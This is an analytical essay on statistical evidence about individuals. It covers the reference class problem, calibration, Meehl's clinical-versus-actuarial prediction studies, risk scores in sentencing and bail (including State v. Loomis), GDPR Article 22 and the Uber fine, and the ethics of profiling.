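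Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024) define it roughly as the problem that arises when an individual belongs to two classes with different rates and neither class contains the other. If one class did contain the other, the usual advice would be to use the narrower one, as long as it has enough members to give a reliable rate.

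Sometimes that advice is enough. At the historian John Hope Franklin's Washington club, a white woman gave him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so she may have relied on the share of black people in the building who were attendants. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, and the share of attendants among black people without uniforms was zero.

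Other cases have no such easy answer. Chang and colleagues cite a comparison of three validated scores for coronary heart disease, which use similar risk factors but come from different sets of patients. For at least 60 percent of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

### The Shonubi case

The best-known legal example is the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, a toll collector from New Jersey. Officers arrested him at John F. Kennedy Airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract, on what seemed to be the last of eight smuggling trips. His sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried in total, but nobody had weighed the earlier loads. A government statistician, David Boyum, estimated the total from data on Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last known trips.

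Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson made the case familiar to philosophers with their article *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001). The title alludes to the common complaint that a court should not hold against someone the traits he happens to share with other offenders. Shonubi belonged to the class Boyum used, but also to many others. Chang and colleagues mention drug smugglers caught anywhere, smugglers from New Jersey caught at that airport, and toll booth operators. Each class would give a different estimate, and a court cannot tell from the data alone which one it should use.

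Some of these classes are better than others. Toll booth operators hardly ever smuggle heroin, so their average is no evidence of how much a smuggler carries. A sensible class would be based on factors that affect the size of a load, such as the method of concealment and the supplier, and nationality would matter only as a rough sign of these. But more than one class would fit that description. Experienced smugglers may carry more than beginners, for example, and Shonubi's final load may be a better guide to his earlier ones than other people's loads.

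Colyvan's later work with Katie Steele treats the choice of class as one of several hidden links between evidence and a conclusion. A figure can be accurate without being relevant to the case, and a higher figure does not remove doubt about its relevance. Steele and Colyvan stress that all evidence has such links. In one prosecution, an expert reported a 1 in 1.1 million chance that a random person would match the DNA from the crime scene, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 million. If contamination or a laboratory mistake would produce a false match once in 10,000 tests, the ratio drops to about 10,000.

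The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the problem affect not only the theory that probabilities are frequencies, but also theories on which they are degrees of belief, logical relations or physical tendencies. Some theories escape it, but he thinks they do so only by leaving it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide their actions.

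### Starting from the group

Dawid, a statistician, asks what could justify treating a group's rate as a member's own risk. In his example, an insurer wants the probability that Sam will die in the next 12 months. It finds people who match him in age, sex, smoking, diet, drinking and exercise, and looks up what share of them died within a year. Someone who thinks of probabilities as frequencies can apply that rate to Sam only if these people are identical to him in every relevant respect, which they are not.

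Someone who thinks of probabilities as personal degrees of belief need only regard the cases as exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results does not affect the probability she gives them. For seven tosses of a coin, she would give the sequence HHTTHTH the same probability as HTHHTHT, or any other sequence with four heads. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that anyone with such beliefs must be certain that the share of heads will settle down to some limit. If she learned that limit, she would have to adopt it as her probability for each single toss.

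Exchangeability depends on what a person knows. A stranger can treat a roomful of students as exchangeable even though some are brilliant, as long as she cannot tell which ones. Once she learns that Karl is one of the brilliant ones, her probability that he fails is no longer the overall failure rate, although that is still the correct rate for the room. Thomson likewise said that the 0.8 in the bus case holds only if one knows nothing else relevant.

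The condition is close to the principle of indifference, by which two propositions that the evidence supports equally should have equal probabilities. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* argues that the step from 80 buses in 100 to a probability of 0.8 needs this principle, and that the principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue and green ones, and switches on a lamp only if the marble is red. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if one treats "on" and "off" as equally likely, but 1/3 if one treats the three colours as equally likely. The second answer is clearly better. According to the philosopher Michael Huemer, this is because one should apply the principle to the possibilities that come first in the order of explanation, and the colour of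 the marble explains the state of the lamp.

The draft applies Huemer's rule to the buses. Employers are liable for their drivers partly because they could have hired or trained them better, so the companies' conduct comes before the crash in the order of explanation. One should therefore start out indifferent between the two companies, not between the 100 buses. The result then depends on details that the usual story omits. If only one company has a careless policy, and that policy gives each of its buses a 5 percent chance of crashing, the bus that crashed is more likely to have been Red, but if the chance is 1 percent, the probability that it was Blue is just under 0.7.

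A proportion never determines a probability by itself. Employers are responsible for their drivers, but that does not show that the analysis should start with the companies. If both companies are equally careless, the probability is again 0.8. Testimony also requires a judgement of indifference, because a witness's accuracy is a rate over many sightings.

Perhaps one could avoid these choices by adding detail about Sam until the rate stopped changing. Dawid calls that final rate Sam's "deep" risk, but doubts that it exists. The class shrinks as the description grows, until only Sam is left. For a coin toss, a complete description of the thumb, the coin and the air might make the outcome predictable, in which case the deep probability of heads would be 0 or 1.

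Even a long record of one person's results can fail to reveal their initial risk. Suppose Karl gains confidence with every pass and loses it with every failure. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The share of red draws eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If Karl ends up failing 90 percent of the time, early bad luck helped produce that rate, and his probability of failing the first attempt was still one half. Dawid notes that criminal careers may be similar, if committing one offence makes the next more likely.

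### Starting from the individual

Dawid then reverses the question and starts from individual probabilities, such as a weather forecaster's daily probability of rain. We can check these against her record without knowing how she arrived at them. Over many days, the share of days with rain should be close to the average of her forecasts, a property statisticians call calibration. This is easy to achieve. In a place where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says "50 percent" is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly says "0 percent" or "100 percent" each day.

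In a stricter test, the inspector can pick out a subset of days, such as the odd-numbered ones, on which it always rains there. The crystal ball passes this test, but the lazy forecaster fails. In the strictest version, the inspector can make any selection that uses only information the forecaster had at the time, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid proved in 1982 that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their probabilities must converge as the forecasts accumulate. The frequencies then nearly determine the individual probabilities, even though nobody has chosen a reference class.

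The theorem concerns the long run, so it does not give a definite probability for any single day or for Karl's exam. No forecasting method is guaranteed to pass the test whatever the weather does. The probabilities also depend on the forecaster's information, so two forecasters can give different probabilities for the same day without either being mistaken. If the second forecaster also knows the wind speed, she will give some of the first one's 40 percent days a higher chance of rain and others a lower chance, and her forecasts for those days will average 40 percent.

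Dawid concludes that individuals have no objective risk for a forecast to match. To assess the probability that a particular prisoner will be violent, he would use everything he knows about that prisoner and others, and he would ask people to trust the figure only if his earlier forecasts had proved reliable. He also sees a case for deliberately using less information, because forecasts based on a few simple traits are easier to check. On this view, an assessor can use a group's rate as her forecast for a member when she knows only that he belongs to the group.

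Makers of risk-scoring software often aim for calibration within groups, for example among both black and white defendants. If 30 percent of the people with a certain score go on to reoffend in each group, then, according to the philosopher Brian Hedden and others, the score has the same evidential value whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that this is the reference class problem again, because everyone belongs to many groups. An invented example makes the difficulty visible. Four hundred people receive a score of 30 percent, and the following numbers reoffend:

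| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Older | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The score is calibrated for men, women, younger people and older people, since 60 of 200 in each group reoffend. But half of the younger men reoffend, compared with only a tenth of the younger women.

Hu adds that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because the people any other predictor got wrong can themselves be counted as a group. This part of the argument proves less than it seems to, because nobody can identify that group until the outcomes are known, and Dawid's strictest test excludes such groups. But the test includes groups that can be identified beforehand, such as younger men, so Hu is right that equal calibration across a few chosen groups doesn't settle what a score implies about one person.

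One remedy is to require calibration across a large collection of overlapping groups. With limited data, many different predictors can still meet this requirement. Chang and colleagues propose using an existing algorithm to reconcile them. When two models disagree about a set of people, the algorithm compares their predictions with what happened in that set and corrects the model that fits badly. This can reduce the disagreement between models, but the resulting estimates still depend on the data and on which groups someone chose to check.

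### The dispute over margins of error

In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke used statistics to argue that group rates are nearly useless for individuals. They examined the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a questionnaire-like instrument that sorts offenders into nine categories. Of the 618 offenders in the data, 192 committed another violent act, including 41 of the 116 (35 percent) in the fifth category.

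A sample of 116 gives only an approximate rate for all offenders of that type. Statisticians express the uncertainty with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 percent of samples. Hart and his co-authors gave an interval of 27 to 44 percent for the fifth category. They then calculated an interval of 3 to 91 percent for "individual risk." They wrote that margins like these made the results "virtually meaningless" for an individual.

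They illustrated the method with a card game in which the player loses if the dealer turns up a diamond and wins otherwise. Over 10,000 deals, the player can expect to win between 74 and 76 percent of the time. Over 100 deals the range is 66 to 82 percent, and they put the range for a single deal at 12 to 99 percent.

*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) shows that the individual intervals are a mistake. Hart and his co-authors used a standard formula for the interval around a group's rate and set the number of people to one. For the fifth category, this means entering a sample of one offender with a reoffending rate of 35 percent, but a single offender's rate can only be 0 or 100 percent. Even with a real sample of one, the formula is unreliable. If the true risk is 20 percent, the supposed 95 percent interval contains it only 80 percent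 of the time. An interval based on a sample of one would also still describe the group's rate, estimated from very little data.

The card game illustrates the opposite of what its inventors intended. Anyone who knows the deck knows that the chance of winning a single deal is 75 percent, with no margin of error. Only the result is uncertain, and a range from 12 to 99 percent does not describe it, because the result must be a win or a loss.

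Imrey and Dawid also explain why no better formula could have worked. Imagine two large populations. In one, everybody has a 60 percent risk of reoffending. In the other, 60 percent of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If someone draws two people at random from either population, the probability is 0.36 that both reoffend, 0.48 that exactly one does, and 0.16 that neither does. Larger samples do not help, because the two populations produce the same pattern of results when each person supplies only one. To tell them apart, one would have to observe the same people repeatedly. Each person in the second population would do the same thing every time, while most people in the first would have mixed results.

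Imrey and Dawid are right about the statistics. Hart and his co-authors reasonably worried that people in the same category may differ in ways the data do not reveal. But if they do, the data give no margin of error for individuals, rather than a wide one. The same worry applies to a psychiatrist's opinion, which comes without any margin of error. In a 2013 paper, Hart and Cooke calculated intervals by a valid method, but these describe groups of people with the same score. The intervals were wide because the study had only 90 offenders, 16 of whom reoffended, and more data would narrow them.

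The difference between the two imagined populations may not matter much to someone setting a release policy, because about 60 of every 100 people released from either would offend. It could matter a great deal to the people themselves, because 40 of every 100 in the second population are harmless and detaining them would prevent no crimes.

### This burglary or some burglary?

An instrument of this kind predicts whether someone will commit any violent act over several years. A criminal trial concerns one particular act, and Di Bello and colleagues base their argument against profile evidence on that difference. They use "profile" to mean a stable trait, such as age, ethnicity or a criminal record, that is statistically linked to a type of crime.

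One argument against using profiles as evidence of guilt has three premises. First, the prosecution must prove the specific hypothesis that the defendant committed this crime at this time and place. Second, evidence supports guilt only if it raises the probability of that hypothesis. Third, a profile raises that probability minimally or not at all. It instead supports the generic hypothesis that the defendant has committed, or will commit, some crime of that type.

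The third premise needs the most defence, because simple arithmetic seems to refute it. Suppose that people with an earlier burglary conviction commit 80 percent of burglaries but make up 1 percent of the population. A conviction is then 80 times as common among burglars as among other people, which looks like a likelihood ratio of 80. Di Bello and colleagues accept this ratio for the generic hypothesis. For the specific one, the ratio is

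P(conviction | he committed this burglary) / P(conviction | he did not)

They agree that the bottom figure is about 1 percent, since nearly everyone who did not commit this burglary has not committed any. But they object to the top figure. Burglaries differ in place, time and method, and so do the people who commit them, so the 80 percent for burglaries in general may be wrong for this one.

In their view, case-specific evidence avoids this defect because it is tied to the crime in question. It does not have to single out one person. If a witness saw a young man leave the building, that counts against a young male defendant, although it would count equally against thousands of others. The statistic that young men commit more burglaries picks out the same people but gives no information about that building on that night. Case-specific evidence also does not have to be a trace left by the crime.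 A documented quarrel with the victim is case-specific even though it comes before the act and helps to predict it. The distinction may also explain why people object less to profiles in bail hearings, where a judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit any offence at all.

An appendix to the paper supports the third premise with four kinds of burglary, each of which accounts for a quarter of the total:

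| Context | Burglars with an earlier conviction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy area, day | 40% | 40 |
| Wealthy area, night | 70% | 70 |
| Poor area, day | 90% | 90 |
| Poor area, night | 95% | 95 |
| All burglaries | 74% | 74 |

The ratios are again based on the assumption that 1 percent of the population has a conviction. Di Bello and colleagues calculate a ratio of 40 for a daytime burglary in a wealthy area, a little over half the overall figure. They infer that a court has no justified estimate if it doesn't know the context, and that the ratio is "effectively undefined".

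The example seems to show the opposite of what they need. A ratio of 40 is strong evidence, ten times as strong as the testimony of the witness who is right 80 percent of the time. The conviction is evidence of guilt in all four contexts. If other, independent evidence has made guilt 50 percent probable, the conviction raises that to between 97.6 and 99 percent, so not knowing the context hardly affects the result. The conviction would be irrelevant only in a context where people with convictions committed 1 percent of burglaries. Such a context may exist, but it is not among the four. A court also usually knows where and when a burglary took place, and it could use the rate for that context if anyone had measured it.

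An unknown ratio therefore differs from a ratio of 1, which would make the evidence irrelevant. Di Bello and colleagues sometimes treat the two alike, first calling the specific ratio unknown and later describing it as "close to one". If the possible values lie on both sides of 1, a court cannot tell whether the evidence helps the prosecution or the defence, and may reasonably ignore it. If they all lie far above 1, the court knows that the evidence helps the prosecution, but not exactly how much.

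They compare profile evidence to an identification by a witness when nobody knows how far away she stood or how good the light was. They say a court should admit that it cannot tell whether the testimony is evidence at all, rather than average over the possible conditions. That seems too strict. If such witnesses are right 80 percent of the time over a realistic mixture of conditions, and nothing suggests that this sighting was unusual, the average is a reasonable guide. The same reasoning applies to burglaries. A court that considers the four contexts equally likely should put the share of convicted burglars at 74 percent, which restores the generic ratio.

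A better explanation of why profiles seem so weak is that someone who fits one can be many times as likely to be guilty as someone who doesn't, yet still be very unlikely to be guilty. Suppose any of a city's 100,000 residents could have committed a daytime burglary in a wealthy area, and 1,000 of them have a conviction. Each of those 1,000 is 66 times as likely to be the burglar as someone without a conviction, but still has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of being the burglar.

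Di Bello and colleagues also consider a defendant who is 50 percent likely to have committed this burglary, and about whom a court then learns for certain that he commits a burglary at some point in his life. This raises the probability of guilt, although they do not see how it would. Anyone who committed this burglary has committed a burglary, so the information rules out only possibilities in which he is innocent. If an innocent suspect would have a 2 percent chance of ever committing one, the probability of guilt rises to 0.5/0.51, or 0.98. If the court instead learns that he was convicted of another burglary, the probability rises only to the extent that people who have burgled once tend to do it again. Di Bello and colleagues are right that this inference needs such a connecting fact, and a stable disposition would supply it.

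The argument is stronger in a real case, *United States v. Vue* (1994), in which two Hmong brothers in Minneapolis faced drug charges after a package of drugs arrived at their address. According to police data, Hmong people were involved in 95 percent of the city's smuggling cases but made up 6 percent of its population, a ratio of about 15. If the package alone made guilt 50 percent probable, the brothers' ancestry would seem to raise that to 93 percent.

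The ratio can be known, but the calculation gets it wrong by using the general population as the comparison group. Once the package is in evidence, the right comparison is with innocent people who receive such packages. If smugglers mostly send drugs to Hmong addresses, sometimes without the residents' knowledge, most innocent recipients will be Hmong too. Suppose 80 percent of them are. The ratio is then 95/80, or about 1.2, and the brothers' ancestry raises the probability of guilt from 50 percent to 54 percent.

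## Do statistical predictions beat individual judgment?

A parole board that distrusts group rates still has to decide whom to release. The usual alternative is the opinion of an expert who has studied the prisoner. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well the two methods predict when both start from the same facts about a person and only a few outcomes are possible, such as violating parole or not.

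Meehl used the term "clinical judgment" for an expert's informal weighing of the facts, including a judge's or an admissions committee's. Actuarial judgment instead applies a fixed rule derived from past frequencies. The two methods can use the same facts but combine them differently. A formula can include a nurse's impression that a patient is withdrawn, and a psychiatrist can weigh numerical test scores by intuition.

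*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the earliest comparison, from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted how 3,000 Illinois offenders would do on parole by counting how many of 21 factors, such as age and earlier offences, were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and they were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail. The count also gave a prediction for every man, including the many whose cases the psychiatrists left undecided.

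A fair test needs predictions from both methods for the same people, because an expert who leaves the hard cases undecided will look more accurate. It also must not give each side facts that the other lacks. If only the expert has extra facts and still predicts less accurately, the result is still informative. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades from an interview, personality tests, an eight-page form and much else. An equation that used only an aptitude test and school grades did about as well for women and better for men.

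### What 136 studies found

The standard review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average than clinical judgment. The data, which Grove and Meehl also summarise, cover 136 studies of health and human behaviour, from medical diagnosis to parole violations.

To compare such different studies, the reviewers converted all the results to a common scale. They counted one method as better only if it led by at least 0.1 on that scale. A difference of that size corresponds to being right 60 percent of the time instead of 50, or to a correlation with the outcome of 0.57 instead of 0.50. The mechanical method did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in eight, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64.

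The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had more facts than the formula, and they never had fewer. Neither professional training nor experience made much difference.

Nearly half the studies were ties, so it would be an exaggeration to say that formulas usually win. But experts hardly ever beat a formula, and the formula is normally cheaper. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a 2006 review of 48 results: 52 percent favoured statistics, 38 percent were comparable and 10 percent favoured clinicians. These reviews are dated in one respect, because most of the formulas in them were simple sums that someone could work out by hand.

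Some clinicians objected that averages are irrelevant to a unique person. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between two revolvers. One has live rounds in one of its six chambers, and the other has them in five. The prisoner will either live or die, but he would be foolish to think the choice doesn't matter.

### The broken leg

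Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose an equation gives Professor X a probability of 0.84 of going to the cinema on Friday night, and someone then learns that he broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare, but it would be absurd to stick to 0.84. Each fact of this kind is rare, but there are many kinds, and together they might affect a good number of people.

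Grove and Meehl accept the example but doubt that it helps parole boards. When an expert and a formula agree, they are equally accurate, so experts who were right in most of the disagreements would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they are not, so experts cannot be right more often than wrong when they depart from the formula. The cast is also unusually good evidence, because it is unmistakable and everybody knows that it keeps people at home. A board member who senses that a prisoner has truly changed may be wrong both about the change and about how much such changes reduce reoffending.

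The argument is sound for disagreements as a whole, but it does not show that every override is a mistake. Experts also depart from a formula by accident, because they weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. Suppose a formula is right in 700 cases out of 1,000. An expert disagrees with it in 200 cases and is right in only 80 of those, so the expert is right in 660 cases overall. But 20 of the disagreements concern real broken legs, and the expert is right in 18 of those. Someone who followed the formula except in those 20 cases would be right in 716 cases, more than either the formula or the expert.

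Grove and Meehl recognise this possibility and suggest that experts should override a formula only when the reason is very clear. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether such selective overrides work.

### Is the contest rigged?

Recht argues that statistical rules win "almost by definition", because Meehl judged both sides by their average success. His argument starts by grouping people about whom the forecaster has exactly the same recorded facts. Let q be the share of one such group who go on to reoffend, and let p be the probability of reoffending that the forecaster gives each of them. A common way of scoring forecasts, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), so lower is better. The group's average score is

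q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q, so the best possible forecast is the group's base rate. Other scoring rules can lead to a different best answer, but it still depends only on q. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that once people have agreed on the score, the best procedure follows.

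The algebra is correct, but it does not explain the studies' results. It shows what a forecaster who already knows q should do, while a real formula has to estimate q from past cases. Burgess did not try to find the best weights for his 21 factors, so the algebra did not guarantee that his count would do well.

The clinicians in most studies had extra facts, and using extra facts well improves a forecaster's average score. If half of a group reoffend, the best forecast from the group's rate has a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Suppose an interview could divide the group into two halves with reoffending rates of 80 and 20 percent. An interviewer who used those rates would score 0.16. The scoring method therefore allowed the clinicians to win, and it was an empirical finding about people that they rarely did.

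Recht is more convincing when he describes how narrow Meehl's question was. It covers only choices with a short list of outcomes and data that a machine can read, although language models can now read many patient records that earlier formulas could not use. Meehl thought that clinicians were indispensable for open-ended problems. Formulas also go out of date when the population changes, and Recht notes that medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within years. An average also counts only the consequences that someone has included in the score. For example, a judge may care about a defendant's children, but no measure of reoffending includes them.

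### What judges do with a score

In American courts, a risk score is normally advice that the judge can ignore. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) summarises several older studies of how judges used such scores. Kentucky introduced a score for defendants awaiting trial, partly to release more of them. Releases did not increase overall, and racial disparities grew, because judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, judges using a risk score sentenced black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, and varied widely in how closely they followed the scores.

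These patterns are hard to explain as judges looking for unusual facts that the statistical predictions left out, unless black defendants happened to have more such facts against them. That explanation is difficult to rule out entirely, because the researchers could not see everything the judges saw.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a randomized trial in Wisconsin that gives better evidence about what a score adds. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and flags a risk of violence. A fixed formula combines these ratings with local considerations, such as how much risk the community will tolerate, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying first. Judges received the assessment in a random selection of bail hearings.

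Judges moved somewhat towards the assessment's recommendations when they saw it. Without it, they required cash bail in 238 hearings, and the assessment had recommended a signature bond in 89 of those (37 percent). With it, they required cash bail in 243 hearings, and it had recommended a signature bond in 70 of them (29 percent).

It is harder to tell whether the judges' decisions improved, because nobody can observe what a person in jail would have done if released. Random selection partly solves this problem, because both sets of hearings should contain about the same share of people who would offend on a signature bond. If fewer people on signature bonds offend in one set, the judges there must have required cash from more of the people who would have offended. By this kind of comparison, the recommendations did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations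 automatically would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judges.

A bail recommendation combines a prediction with a choice about how much risk to accept, so this result is weaker evidence against Meehl than it appears. In the hearings without the assessment, judges required cash in about 25 percent of cases, while following the formula would have meant requiring it in about 36 percent. A cautious formula can lead to cash bail for many harmless people even if the risk ratings behind it are good. The judges may also have learned useful things at the hearing. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any particular instrument has the advantage that formulas had in the 136 studies.

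*Triage Score* (2026) uses a more recent trial of the same instrument, in Utah, to compare judges alone, judges with the assessment, and the assessment alone. The researchers recorded all the information the judges had at the time. Such data could help show whether judges depart from a score because of facts it leaves out or because they weigh the same facts differently.

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool whose developer keeps the formula secret. COMPAS rates people from one to ten on three scales, and Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The judge ruled out probation,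 citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis appealed, arguing in part that the scores violated his right to an individualized sentence. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) quotes the developer's guide, which says that risk assessment "is about predicting group behavior". The state corrections department had explained that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and failures under supervision, will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence.

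The court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may help a judge decide whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but they cannot be the deciding factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must include a warning that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and "not a particular high-risk individual".

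That warning is true, but it also applies to a judge's experience. A judge who thinks that a man with five parole violations will probably violate parole again is relying on how other such men behaved. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill, who argued similarly in 1952 that a doctor could learn nothing from earlier patients if every patient were truly unique. COMPAS differed from a judge's experience because it was secret and no one had yet tested it on a Wisconsin population. These are good reasons for caution about COMPAS, but they would not apply to a score that was published and tested locally.

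The rule that a score must not be determinative is also difficult to apply. The trial judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. If that is always so, the scores have no effect. If they sometimes change the sentence, the sentence in those cases depends on them, even though other factors weighed more. The court seems to have wanted judges to use the scores without the scores by themselves changing any outcome, and it is not clear that this is possible.

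The Supreme Court of Wisconsin relied on judges to keep sentences individual by disregarding scores that did not fit the person. It cited the corrections department's expectation that staff would disagree with a score in about 10 percent of cases because of circumstances the score misses. That figure does not show whether the staff would be right to disagree. If they override the score in the wrong cases, their decisions will look more individual but be less accurate.

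### Article 22 and the Uber fine

European law is less concerned with how much weight a score has than with whether a human took part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone.

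The article makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. European regulators said in 2017 that human involvement must be more than a "token review", so a company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve every score.

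In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the restrictions on automated decisions, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated credit scores, and banks and other businesses made the decisions. According to Rijo, the court held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the business using it "draws strongly" on it. The agency can therefore be subject to the restrictions even when a bank employee makes the final decision, if that employee nearly always follows the score. Since February 2026, the United Kingdom has instead allowed most significant automated decisions as long as there are safeguards.

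In the largest recent case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine.

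A driver's ratings describe that driver's own work, not the habits of a group. Replacing them with a base rate would have made the decisions less individual, but the breach would have been the same, because no human took part. Article 22 requires a person's attention but not evidence about the individual. An employee who seriously considered each case and then deactivated drivers because of a group's fraud rate might therefore satisfy it, although other laws could forbid this.

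### What can a reviewer add?

A reviewer who sees only the facts that went into a score can catch an obvious error, such as a file that belongs to someone else, but otherwise can only weigh the same facts differently. The 136 studies give little reason to expect that doing so would improve the prediction.

Reviews are more useful when they bring in new evidence. Suppose that 90 percent of the drivers whom fraud software flags are cheating. One flagged driver shows a receipt proving that his phone was in a repair shop and was sending false locations. If half of the honest flagged drivers could produce evidence like this, but only one cheat in a hundred could, the receipt has a likelihood ratio of 50 in his favour. The odds that he cheated fall from 9:1 to 0.18:1, a probability of about 15 percent. A reviewer who only thinks the driver sounds sincere in a phone call may have learned almost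 nothing, because cheats can sound sincere too.

On this view, the most valuable part of Article 22 is the right to respond. The person being judged is the most likely source of a fact the software missed, and the reviewer's job is to check it. A hearing might also have value apart from accuracy. Rijo says the rule exists to keep a human answerable for decisions that change lives, and a driver may reasonably want someone to explain why he can no longer work. But a company that offers reviews for these reasons should not claim they make its decisions more accurate unless it has checked.

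Uber could partly check its reviewers' judgment by comparing how often the drivers they reinstated later turned out to be cheating with how often flagged drivers reinstated at random did. Meehl called for the same kind of check at the end of his 1954 book. He wrote that when a clinician insists a case is different, we have to study how often such claims are right, and therefore "always the actuary will have the final word".

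## Can accurate profiling be wrong?

Profiling means treating people differently because their traits correlate with some conduct. Suppose a profile is accurate, so that the groups do differ in how often their members engage in that conduct, and the police, insurer or employer knows by how much. Profiling may then seem as harmless as any other good forecast.

Schauer defended much of this position in his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that nobody can avoid generalising, and that judgments that look individual are generalisations too. A customs officer who searches a traveller because he is sweating, and not because of his nationality, still assumes that smugglers sweat more often than other travellers. But Schauer saw reason to forbid the police from using race, even when it has some value in predicting crime, because people tend to give it more weight than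 the statistics justify.

The philosopher Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, also holds that profiling is a universal feature of human thinking and not wrong in itself, although even statistically sound profiles can be objectionable. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, points out that victims of discrimination generalise too. For example, women whom employers have treated unfairly can reasonably expect future employers to treat them unfairly.

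Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser made the best-known case for racial profiling by the police in their article *Racial Profiling* (2004). They assume that members of some racial groups commit certain crimes at higher rates, and that searching them more often helps to reduce crime. They do not defend abusive stops. Even when a stop is not abusive, innocent people feel humiliated and resentful at being singled out, but Risse and Zeckhauser think that most of this harm comes from how society treats black people in other ways. Without that background, a stop might be a nuisance to a black driver, like a bag check at a museum.

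Annabelle Lever replied in *Why Racial Profiling Is Hard to Justify* (2005) that the police cannot discount a harm just because racism makes people vulnerable to it. They profile people in the society that actually exists, where the practice strengthens the public association between black people and crime. It also places an extra burden on people already harmed by racism.

Lever seems right about this. If racism and profiling together cause a harm, ending either would prevent it, and a police chief can change a search policy much sooner than anyone can end racism. But her reply does not show that the harm outweighs the benefits. That depends on how many innocent people the police stop, how badly the stops affect them and how much crime the policy prevents.

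### Ten times the rate, and still 99 percent innocent

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people commit a certain offence each year, but in one group the rate is 1 in 100. If the police stop 1,000 members of this group at random, they can expect to find 10 offenders and 990 innocent people. As with the residents who had a burglary conviction, nearly everyone who fits the profile is innocent.

The group may also contain only a minority of the offenders. In a city of a million people, with 50,000 in the group, the group would contain 500 offenders and the rest of the city 950. Stopping every member would affect 49,500 innocent people and still miss about two thirds of the offenders.

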